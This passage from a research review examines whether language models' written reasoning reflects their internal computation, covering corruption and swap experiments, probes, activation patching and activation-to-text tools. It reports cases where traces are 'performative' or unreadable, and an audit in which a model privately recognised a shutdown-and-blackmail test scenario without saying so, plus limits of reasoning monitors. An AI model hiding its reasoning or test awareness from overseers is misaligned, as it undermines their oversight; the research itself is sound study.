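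Ballon and colleagues also gave stronger models unfinished traces that had led weaker models to wrong answers. The stronger models often repeated the mistake when they had to answer at once, but often recovered when they could continue reasoning. A text's apparent influence therefore depends on whether the model can reconsider it.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) used a stricter version of the swap in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and some on worked solutions. They then replaced each trace with five traces of similar length that the same model had written for other questions. The probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.90 in one Qwen run trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 in one Gemma run. It fell by only 0.05 at one checkpoint of a Gemma model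 trained on worked solutions.

Because every drop was above zero, Sullivan and Koller conclude that none of the models was using the trace only as extra time to compute, which any tokens would provide. This is reasonable for Qwen, but a drop of 0.05, though statistically significant, is weak support. The large drops could also occur if a model ignored every step and copied the last number, since a trace for another question usually ends in a different number.

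### Recovering from damage

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that models repair a lot of damage to their reasoning when they can continue it. They chose problems that all nine of their open-weight models had solved, including 600 in mathematics, and altered each trace at five points. The seven alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. The model then wrote eight continuations from each altered trace, and passed if at least five reached the right answer.

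Most models recovered from the alterations nearly every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Early alterations did more harm than late ones. One model, interrupted by a passage about slavery in the United States, wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and returned to the problem.

The inserted text changed what the models did even when it did not change the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, but after the Wikipedia paragraphs, traces from the smallest model were more than seven times as long as the originals, and those from QwQ-32B were more than twice as long. All the models could already solve these problems, so restarting from the question may also have been easy for them.

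Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, although it was supposed to preserve the content. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand. Sentences expressing doubt made up 15.3 percent of unaltered traces but 7.6 percent of what models wrote after a paraphrase. Even when the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of a trace, several models wrote traces about 60 percent shorter.

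Von Recum and colleagues infer that expressions of doubt help models recover. To test this, they added "Wait" after each alteration on a set of logic problems. This raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration was the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning, inserted early in the trace. It added about 3 points or less for the other six alterations at that point. The word affects what follows, perhaps because the model treats it as doubt about the last step, or perhaps because similar words came before a new attempt in its training data.

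### When the text already states the answer

Researchers often insert errors at different places in a solution and infer that the important calculation happens where errors affect the answer most. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how this inference can fail. The study took worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, divided each into thirds, and corrupted one third at a time, for example by changing plus to minus or adding 1 to a number.

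When given an intact solution, the small model Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 97 percent of the time. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution made no real difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21 percent. With only the question, accuracy was 6 percent. The model's answer seems to depend on the solution, especially its final steps.

However, the solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia replaced this sentence with one that contained no number and repeated the test. Corrupting the last third then reduced accuracy from 96 to 92 percent, a drop of 4 points instead of 76. Most of the apparent importance of the final steps therefore came from the sentence that stated the answer.

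The pattern reversed on 60 artificial problems whose solutions define their quantities early and don't restate the answer at the end. Another small model, Phi-3-mini, fell from 80 percent to 3 percent when Garcia corrupted the first third, but only to 70 percent when he corrupted the last third.

Garcia then combined correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect closing answers.

| Steps | Closing answer | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
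|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the closing answer matters far more than the steps, which is true when the closing answer is correct. The steps then change accuracy by at most 5 points, because a correct closing answer hides their effect. When the closing answer is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in one model and by about 30 in the other.

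When correct steps ended in a wrong answer, larger models adopted that answer less often. Qwen 2.5-7B adopted it every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1 percent of the time. Size may not explain the whole difference, because Garcia used a more forceful wrong ending for the smaller models than for Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B.

Replacement text can also have effects of its own. One placeholder sentence about checking the computation led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. Garcia recommends that every corruption study test the model with the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and corrupt every position instead of just one.

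These models were reading solutions from a benchmark, so the results concern how a model uses finished text, not how it works while writing its own.

### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, ran similar tests on three models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, using traces the models had written themselves. Liu took traces that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, changed some of the numbers, and added the marker that comes before the answer. When Liu corrupted every number except the correct answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered correctly every time. When Liu corrupted that number too, accuracy fell to 8 percent.

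Adding a wrong number after the correct answer had a similar effect. Qwen and the Llama model gave the wrong number 87 to 95 percent of the time. They did so less often when the wording didn't present the number as an answer. Qwen copied the number 89 percent of the time when the number followed "the answer is", 45 percent when it stood alone, and 21 percent when it followed "Note:". The third model, Gemma, copied wrong numbers only 12 to 19 percent of the time on the subset of problems where Liu could run the test reliably.

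A further comparison shows that the steps contained information the models could have used.

| Trace given to the model | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong steps, wrong final number | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 40% | 18% | 6% |

Correct steps barely helped Qwen when they were followed by a wrong final number. It could often finish the calculation when there was no final number to copy, though about three quarters of the problems recovered this way needed only one more operation.

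Liu also let the models write freely and found that their answers matched the last number in the trace about 97 percent of the time, and at least 90 percent of the time when the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence of copying, because a model that miscalculates, writes down the result and then reports it will also produce a match.

Copying affects how we should interpret the other tests. If a model only copies the 21 from the trace 7, 15, 21, its answer will change when we cut off or corrupt the end of the trace, or swap in a trace for another sum. Each test will correctly show that the model uses its text, but it uses only one number, and the tests don't show how that number got there. To find out whether the earlier steps matter, researchers should cut the trace before the answer first appears.

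Liu found much less copying in larger models. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the added wrong number 9.5 percent of the time, yet it adopted Garcia's wrong closing answer every time. Liu left the step with the right answer in place and added the wrong number after it, while Garcia replaced the closing answer with a forcefully worded wrong one. Such differences in test design can determine whether a model appears to follow its reasoning or ignore it.

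### Scrambled text still helps

Liu's small models kept 68 to 87 percent of the benefit of having a trace when its steps were shuffled, although we would expect a model that followed the written argument to do badly with the steps out of order. Most of the loss came from moving the answer, since accuracy returned almost to normal when Liu kept the step with the answer at the end and shuffled only the others.

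Large models tolerate even more disorder. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested three of them on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Shuffling the lines of a trace barely lowered accuracy. When the words were scrambled across the whole trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 90 percent, OLMo-3.1-32B 78 percent and gpt-oss-120b 62 percent. With no trace, DeepSeek and OLMo solved none of the problems, and with random tokens no model exceeded 13 percent.

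Scrambling the words leaves all the numbers in the text, including the answer wherever the trace states it, so a model may be able to pick out the answer without following an argument. This would also help explain why Ballon and colleagues found so little benefit in shuffled traces. They shuffled tokens, which breaks up many words and numbers, and their models had to answer with a letter. Shuffling tokens also removed the whole benefit in Liu's models.

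Other studies suggest that the useful content lies in short pieces of text. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), written reasoning still helped when only short runs of words stayed in order, while questions needed much longer intact runs to remain usable. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so relevant vocabulary alone isn't enough.

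*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything from its traces except numbers and symbols, with little effect on performance. It then replaced each written number with a single special token. The models multiplied two five-digit numbers better than they did with ordinary traces, but did worse on another task in which the tokens had to store larger numbers. On such tasks, the trace seems mainly to store intermediate results, and the sentences around them seem to add little.

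Derivability checks, which test whether an answer follows from the written steps, assume that the steps have an order. But an answer may pass such a check even though the model would have given the same answer with the steps scrambled.

### Training on traces from the wrong maze

If traces help because their steps solve the problem, training a model on steps that solve a different problem should remove the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on mazes in a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from a standard search algorithm called A\*, which gives each cell $n$ a score

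$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ estimates the number still to go. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Its log lists every cell it considers and every cell it finishes exploring, with their costs.

The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from each maze's log and solution. A second learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with each log swapped for one from a different maze. A third received no logs. A program replayed the logs that the models wrote and rejected any that contained an illegal operation or did not lead to the path the model gave as its answer. The results on new mazes of the same kind were as follows.

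| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | none written |
| Solutions with the right logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions with logs for other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on irrelevant logs did as well as the one trained on correct logs. When separate models were trained on a second type of maze, the one trained on irrelevant logs was much more accurate, at 89.1 percent against 56.2 percent. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the path then raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs for these mazes from 56 to 89 percent, but the share of its correct answers that had a valid log fell from 81 to 43 percent.

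Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the logs. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion of swapped logs approached 100 percent. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness in traces.

The experiment shows that a trace can help without containing steps that solve the problem. It doesn't show what the network does with the irrelevant tokens, because the researchers changed the training data and did not edit traces during the test. Writing a log gives the network many more forward passes before it gives a path, and the network may use the cached vectors from those passes to work out the solution. It may also have learned something general about how mazes are laid out from training on the logs.

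It is also uncertain how far the result applies to large language models. The maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were never trained on ordinary text, so they could not have learned what words usually mean. Large models learn from human writing, where "therefore" and "15" have regular uses. In the swap test by Ballon and colleagues, another question's trace gave the models little or no benefit and sometimes did considerable harm, which supports this objection.

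Valmeekam and colleagues answer that traces from large models are too long and ambiguous to check formally, and that outsiders can't see the data that produced them. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, in the same three ways and report largely consistent results. These results weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the fine-tuning taught the model to write irrelevant traces, and models without such training may still depend on relevant ones.

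### Tokens as stored state

To make sense of these results, Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning tokens are the state of a computation, meaning the information it needs to continue. Unlike a log, state doesn't have to record what the computation has already done.

Their program for computing Catalan numbers, which adds 10 to each number it writes, shows why a causal test can't settle what the text means. Suppose the program has written 11, 11, 12 and 15, and we change the 15 to 16. It then writes 26 and 58, and reports 48 instead of 42. The written number affects the answer, but the 15 stands for 5, so a reader who takes it to mean fifteen has misunderstood it.

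Language models don't necessarily use such a code. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on natural language may lead models to store information in words with their usual meanings. They also point out that the same tokens would have to both carry the computation forward and describe it to a reader, and that the best text for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

Sullivan and Koller found small departures from ordinary meaning in the traces of models trained by reinforcement learning. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30 percent discount. A Llama model wrote that $100 was the total cost of the dog, subtracted $30, and correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another problem, the trace contains the false equation 2 − 25 = 23, but the final answer of 23 is correct. A person can still work out the correct text in both cases.

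Sullivan and Koller measured how readable traces were by giving parts of them, without the question, to other language models and having those models guess the answer. Traces from Llama and Gemma were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on worked solutions. Qwen's traces were about equally easy to follow after either kind of training. Much of what Qwen had to learn was to stop after its first answer, so it needed to learn less new behaviour. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found unreadable passages in the traces of much larger models. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, so the models were using text that people could not understand.

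An edit gives better evidence about what the text means to the model when the ordinary reading predicts a specific new answer. A drop in accuracy alone could occur with almost any encoding of information in the text. But if changing a written 15 to 16 moves the total from 21 to 22, or changing a stride from 7 to 8 moves the answer to 395, the model has used the number much as a reader would. This supports the ordinary reading of that number only. If the surrounding sentence also includes a claim that the model checked the sum twice, the edit does not test that claim.

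## What do measurements inside the model show that the text does not?

Researchers record a model's activations as it works, and sometimes replace them, to find out when the network reached its answer and what else it represented along the way. Editing the trace can't show either of these, though it can show that the written words affect the answer.

### When the answer becomes readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on four-option multiple-choice questions. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways.

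- An internal probe received the model's activations up to that point. The researchers had trained it on other questions to predict the letter the model would end up choosing.
- A forced answer came from the model itself, after the researchers cut its trace short.
- An outside reader, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the text so far. It named a letter if the text pointed to one, and otherwise replied "N/A".

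The researchers scored all three predictions against the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

Accuracy depended heavily on the probe's design. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company where most of the researchers work, reports that probes using the activations at a single token reached at most 31.85 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 percent. The best "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each position in the trace so far, averaged 87.98 percent on the easier of two question sets.

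That easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recall. The probe and the forced answer were accurate on it from the start of the trace, while the outside reader could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually together.

Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative if the model goes on writing as though it were still working out an answer that its activations already reveal. Goodfire adds that the word does not imply deception. At any one point, performativity is the gap in accuracy between the probe (or the forced answer) and the reader. To get a single figure for a whole set of questions, the researchers compared how fast the accuracies rise:

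$$\text{performativity rate} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the slope of a smoothed accuracy curve. The researchers measured the difference in slopes at every 5 percent of the trace and averaged the results to get the rate. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 95 percent over a trace, while the reader's rises from 40 to 95 percent. With the whole trace as one unit of time, the average slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, and the rate is 0.45. If both accuracies rise at the same pace, the rate is zero.

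| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate differs greatly between easy and hard questions for DeepSeek-R1 but much less for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones. A rate near zero doesn't mean that the text reveals everything, because a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would also produce a rate of zero.

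Which questions are easy depends on the model. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A probe's accuracy in predicting the model's answer at the start of the trace increased with model size, although it differed little among the three models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace.

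### Readable is not the same as settled

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 90 percent before the trace began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same.

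Part of the gap comes from the instructions to the outside reader, which had to reply "N/A" unless the text itself pointed to an answer. There is almost no text at the start of a trace, so any question the model could answer at once will produce a gap, even if the model then uses its trace to check that answer, as people who are 90 percent sure may still want to rule out the alternatives. The gap therefore does not establish that the answer was already final and that the rest of the trace had no effect on it.

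Stopping the model early is a better test of whether the later text matters. Researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU while keeping about 97 percent of the original accuracy, and saved 33 percent on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. The later text therefore seldom improved the result on the easy MMLU questions, and roughly a third of the text was unnecessary even on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions.

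Boppana and colleagues also examined steps in a trace that express backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.0 such steps per 100 in MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent, and 4.5 per 100 in its other traces. They say these steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's estimate, which is too strong for a ratio of 2.25 to 1. A "wait" in a trace is modest evidence that the model was uncertain.

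The timing was even less consistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations twice as often after a shift in the probe's estimate as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond it did not. In gpt-oss-120b, the written change of mind tended to come before the shift. The patterns also changed with how many steps the researchers counted as "after". In individual traces, the probe's estimate and the text can still change at about the same point. On a question about Python, for example, the probe predicted an answer that is right for Python 2 until about when the trace began to discuss Python 3.

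### Sub-answers that form during writing

The results are different for arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt included three worked examples showing how to write the steps, so a typical trace gives B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

The researchers used 10,000 problems to train a linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer. They tested the probes on 2,000 other problems that shared no sums with the first set, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums such as 2 + 3 = 5.

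Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probes identified A correctly 17.9 percent of the time and B 50.5 percent. During the trace, the best probes for both were right at least 97 percent of the time, and their accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text. Eight other models behaved similarly. Across all nine, accuracy before writing was at most 26 percent for A and between 29 and 67 percent for B, and during the trace it reached at least 93 percent for both.

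Two comparisons make the result more convincing. When the prompt stated a value directly, such as B = 2, a probe could read it perfectly before the trace began, so the probes could find values in the prompt. When a problem included a third variable that the answer did not require, no probe read its value correctly more than 44 percent of the time, which suggests that the model never fully computed it.

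Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching on the finished traces. Replacing activations at positions in the trace could change the final answer, but replacing those in the original problem did not. The later steps had the most influence.

They conclude that such traces are "faithful reflections of the model's internal computation". They have good evidence that the model obtains the intermediate values as it writes them, then uses what is stored at those positions to produce the answer. But this evidence doesn't show how the network gets from 2 + 3 to 5. The network might use parallel paths like those Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, and the trace would look the same.

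### Why both results can be right

The two studies differ mainly in the work their questions require. A model that has learned a historical term can retrieve its meaning in the first forward pass. Other questions have dependent steps, so the model must find B before it can find A. GPQA-Diamond questions often have several such steps, and DeepSeek-R1's answers to them also became readable only gradually.

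However, difficulty can't fully explain why the answer appeared late. A model with 7 billion parameters can easily compute 2 + 3, yet the probe found the sum before the trace only about half the time. The worked examples may be the reason, since they indicate that the model can write the sum out later. If so, the network could have computed the answer sooner but had no need to.

The studies also used different probes. In the study by Boppana and colleagues, single-token probes failed almost completely on the same traces where attention probes did well, so a failed linear probe does not show that information is absent. This matters less for Kudo and colleagues. Their problems all had a fixed format, so they could train one probe for each position, and their patching results agree with the probes. Still, they found only that no single position contained the answer in a form that a linear probe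 could read.

Evidence about when a model has its answer on one task therefore doesn't tell an auditor when it has its answer on another. The same model may have its answer before it writes out its reasoning on a history question but only afterward on an algebra problem, and the two traces may look equally deliberate.

### A count that is present but unused

When a probe finds an early answer in the activations, the network may not be using it. Dai and Fan tested directly whether networks use what a probe finds, in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models counted identical items and answered immediately, without a trace.

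They first fitted linear regressions at four depths in each network to estimate the number of items from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The best estimate, rounded to a whole number, was exactly right for 69 to 96 percent of strings within a model's counting capacity, depending on the model. The share of exact estimates was highest in early layers and had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

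The signal weakened beyond the capacity. A perfect estimate would rise by 1 for each extra item. For strings up to 20 percent longer than the capacity, the estimate from the earliest layer measured rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models, and by only 0.06 in the sixth. The estimate from the last layer fell as the true count rose in all six models. Dai and Fan's summary is that the count "stays readable in early layers", but no layer gave the exact number more than 11 percent of the time, so the remaining signal is only a rough indication of size.

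When a model answered correctly above capacity but its trace contained no completed count, Dai and Fan inferred that the count was available internally. The measurements give that inference little support. Just above capacity, the models were right more often than the regression, so the networks may have encoded the exact count in a form that a linear estimate misses, or the models may sometimes have been right by chance.

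Dai and Fan then moved the activations along the direction defined by their regression, which raises or lowers the estimated count. If a model used this direction to produce its answer, moving the estimate from 30 to 50 should change the answer in the same way. In essentially every layer of every model, the answer stayed the same. The edits were sizable. In one model, a change of 20 counts moved the last layer's activations by 57 percent of the distance between two real count states. The only exception was gpt-oss-120b, where extreme edits in late layers sometimes changed the answer to one fixed number, whatever the target.

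When the researchers instead replaced all the last-layer activations at that token with those from a second prompt, the first token of the answer changed to match the second prompt in all 20 trials for each model. It still matched the second prompt when they set the readable direction back to its original value. The last token therefore contains the count in at least two forms, and the form that the regression could read did not produce the answer.

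The directions that produce the answer become active late in the network. They are not specific to counting, since they also carry numbers that the model copies from the prompt or looks up in a list.

### Where the model uses the count

The count has more influence earlier in the network, across the positions of the items. Dai and Fan shifted the count at all of these positions in the middle layers. In three of the six models, the answer moved in the same direction, by 0.2 to 0.5 for every shift of one item, and in the other three it hardly moved. For counts beyond the models' capacities, the same edit had almost no effect.

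A more precise experiment combined two strings. Suppose one string, the recipient, has 20 items, and another, the donor, has 30.

1. The researchers run the model on each string and save the activations.
2. They copy the activations of the donor's last few items over those of the recipient's last few items, from an early layer upward. The text in the context is still the recipient's.
3. They add, say, 5 new items and ask for the total.

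A model that continues from the copied state should answer 35, while one that counts what is in the text should answer 25.

In gpt-oss-20b, copying the last eight items made the model answer with exactly the donor's count plus the number of new items in 10 of 13 test cases. In gemma-4-26b, which needed twelve items, this happened in 9 of 20 cases, and in gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. In the controls, neither writing a model's own activations back nor copying from a donor with the same count changed its answers. When the copied items came from earlier in the donor string, the model generally continued from the count at that earlier point.

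These models use a running count spread over the last several items. In gpt-oss-20b, copying only one, two or four items had no effect, so the count is not stored at a single position where a simple probe would find it. But in two of the three models, fewer than half of the cases matched the prediction exactly, so the copied items are probably only part of the mechanism.

### What the text can restore

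Dai and Fan applied the same operation in gemma-4-26b to a task without counting. The prompt places several objects at named locations and describes a series of swaps, and the model must state where one object ended up. When it answered at once, the model was always right after one swap, right about 90 percent of the time after two, and right only 40 to 71 percent of the time after four. Even after four swaps, it could always report the last one.

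The researchers took pairs of histories with different first swaps and identical second swaps. They copied the activations for the line describing the second swap from one history to the other. Since the words on that line were the same in both histories, copying them could change only what the network had carried over from the first swap.

When asked where an affected object was, the model gave the donor's location in 28 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the number of objects and the kind of donor. When the researchers wrote back the model's own activations instead, it still gave that wrong location in 13 to 39 percent of cases. The effect was modest in some conditions, such as one where the rates were 47 and 39 percent. But when the researchers asked which locations the first swap had named, the model gave the real ones every time. It still had access to the text of the history, even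 though its answers about the outcome often followed a different one.

They then switched reasoning on for 40 cases in which the copied activations had given the model a wrong location. They made the same replacement and let the model write before answering. One trace ran out of tokens. The model gave the right location in 38 of the other 39 cases. In its traces, it listed the starting positions again and applied both swaps in order.

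The count at the last token, the count across the last items and the locations of the objects are all present in the activations, but a probe alone would not show which of them affect the answer. The count across the last items affected it, while the count at the last token, in the form that the regression could read, did not. The locations also affected the answer, but only until the model wrote out the history again. A researcher who had measured the activations before the trace began, and assumed that the trace would merely justify what was already there, would have predicted the wrong answer in nearly all of those 39 cases.

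The edited traces were longer than the unedited ones (203 tokens versus 135 with three objects) but showed no other sign of the replacement. An auditor reading them would have found correct steps and a correct answer, and would have been right to think the steps produced the answer.

To restore a state this way, the model needs a record it can go back to. In object tracking, every swap is listed with its locations, so the model can redo the swaps one by one. In a row of identical items, nothing connects a written "20" to the item the model had reached when it wrote the number. Dai and Fan use this to explain why reasoning left the median counting capacity unchanged. On object tracking, 12 of the 13 models they tested could follow longer histories with reasoning on than off, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. The explanation fits the data, but the replacement experiment covers only one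 model and histories of two swaps.

There are also large differences between models that the medians don't show. With reasoning on, the two gpt-oss models could count 64 and 113 percent further, and in their traces they went through the string again with regular subtotals. Gemma-4-26b's capacity fell by 40 percent because in its traces it counted, wrote that the total might be wrong, counted again in groups and ran out of tokens.

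### Predicting a strategy label

Activations can also be used to predict what kind of trace a model will write. Pang and Wang tested this on their two models, the first trained without one-input functions and the second with them. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether the judge labeled a trace as derivation or enumeration, using the activations at a single token. That token was either at the start of the trace or at a set point up to 1,500 tokens into it.

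Such a classifier could succeed by recognising the function in a problem rather than the model's strategy, if the model enumerates for most problems with that function. Pang and Wang therefore compared the classifier with a null condition in which they shuffled the labels among traces that shared both a function and a test set.

Suppose a function has 80 enumerations and 20 derivations in one test set. Shuffling the labels within that function leaves those counts unchanged, so a classifier that recognises only the function does as well as before, while one that had information about individual traces does worse. This precaution was necessary because the classifier scored 76 percent in the null condition for the second model, on a measure where guessing would give 50.

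For the first model, the classifier beat the null condition at the start of the trace (p < 0.001), before the model had written any analysis of the function. For the second, it did so only after the model had written its analysis. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model may approach unfamiliar problems with a "preselected behavior", while the second may commit later and take more of the problem into account.

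The first half of this interpretation is doubtful. At the start of a trace, the activations depend almost entirely on the prompt, and two traces that answer the same prompt begin from the same activations. The classifier must therefore have detected a difference between prompts with the same function and test set, such as the length of the output or the number of solutions requested. The first model's strategy would then depend on the problem after all, though perhaps on superficial features of it. Training a classifier on those features alone would show how much the activations add to the prediction.

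The late result for the second model is also hard to interpret, because this model seldom enumerated and so gave the classifier few examples to learn from. An effect too small to detect may still exist.

A successful prediction also does not show that the network uses this information to choose its strategy. The count at the last token was readable too, but changing it had no effect. A stronger test would change the activations along the classifier's direction and check whether the model switches from enumeration to derivation on the same problem. Even a switch would show only what controls the method displayed in the text, not how the network calculates the digits.

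### Could a better reader find it in the text?

When a probe outperforms an outside reader, the text may lack the information, or the reader may have missed it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that help tell these two explanations apart. Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting whether someone has intervened in its reasoning, or identifying how its answer compares with its usual ones.

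The readers were versions of GPT-5.2, given a description of the task and in some cases a few labelled examples. The researchers compared them with several kinds of activation probe and with TF-IDF, a decades-old technique that uses only the text. TF-IDF ignores word order and gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. A simple classifier then learns which words go with which label.

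For most tasks, the score was the share of positive cases a method flagged multiplied by the share of negative cases it did not flag. A method that flags 90 percent of the positives and does not flag 80 percent of the negatives scores 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores zero. The most important results come from tests on material unlike the training data, where a method can't rely on accidental patterns in one dataset.

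On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or TF-IDF classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 reader. One of the largest gaps was in predicting whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. To get reliable labels, the researchers generated 50 continuations from each point and kept only the points where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the lengths of the traces, since long traces are more likely to be near their end. Given a random point where Qwen was about to stop and a random point where it was not, every probe ranked them correctly more than 90 percent of the time, even when trained only on subjects other than mathematics and tested on mathematics puzzles. The GPT-5.2 readers did worse than chance on the same test because they nearly always predicted that Qwen was about to stop. This is an understandable mistake, as Qwen often states its answer and then starts again, and in one trace it checked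 the same answer 13 times.

However, TF-IDF did about as well as the attention probes on average across the seven main tasks. It had no access to activations, so much of the useful information for those tasks must have been in the words, and GPT-5.2 failed to use it. The probes and TF-IDF had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, which GPT-5.2 lacked. The readers also matched or beat the other methods on several tasks, particularly when predicting a model's response to a follow-up. Most methods were close to chance on a task that involved recognising reasoning that leads to an unusual answer.

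*Reasoning Theater* has the same imbalance, because Boppana and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of traces but gave Gemini only instructions. A classifier trained on the text of those traces might narrow the gap but could not close it, because at the start of a trace the only text is the question.

A probe can also outperform a reader of the text because it effectively has access to more of that text. If a task hides the first half of a trace from the reader, the activations in the second half still contain information about the hidden words, since attention carries it forward. Ivanova and colleagues warn against tasks of this kind. A comparison supports a claim about unwritten information only if both methods cover the same text and the text-based method is strong.

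### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. To find things nobody thought to look for, researchers at Anthropic built a tool that describes activations in ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The tool starts as two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

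Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him, giving ethical reasons, and its trace did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5 percent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them its text almost never mentioned one.

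These descriptions are also text, so their relation to the computation must be tested, as a trace's must. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. The two copies could develop a private code, like the Catalan program that adds 10 to each number it writes. The rebuilt vectors would then be accurate even though the descriptions were misleading. Both copies begin as ordinary language models, so they will probably keep most words close to their usual meanings, but this is not guaranteed. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

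A description may correctly report that the activations represent the situation as a test, but, as with counting, this does not show that the representation affected the model's behaviour. The model might have refused to blackmail the engineer anyway. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the representation and check whether the behaviour changes.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages, over many positions in text, a linear estimate of how changes in one layer's activations affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. It identified intermediate steps in a model's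 reasoning more reliably than the original, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey call the work preliminary. The filter may occasionally remove a word that looks spurious but represents a real concept the researchers did not expect.

Anthropic has nevertheless moved its research in this direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the company's team was giving less priority to a complete account of how networks work and more to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team has found it easier to translate activations into text than to explain the full mechanism, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this translation. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to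 be a primary line of defence.

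## When must a model reason in text, and what can a reader then detect?

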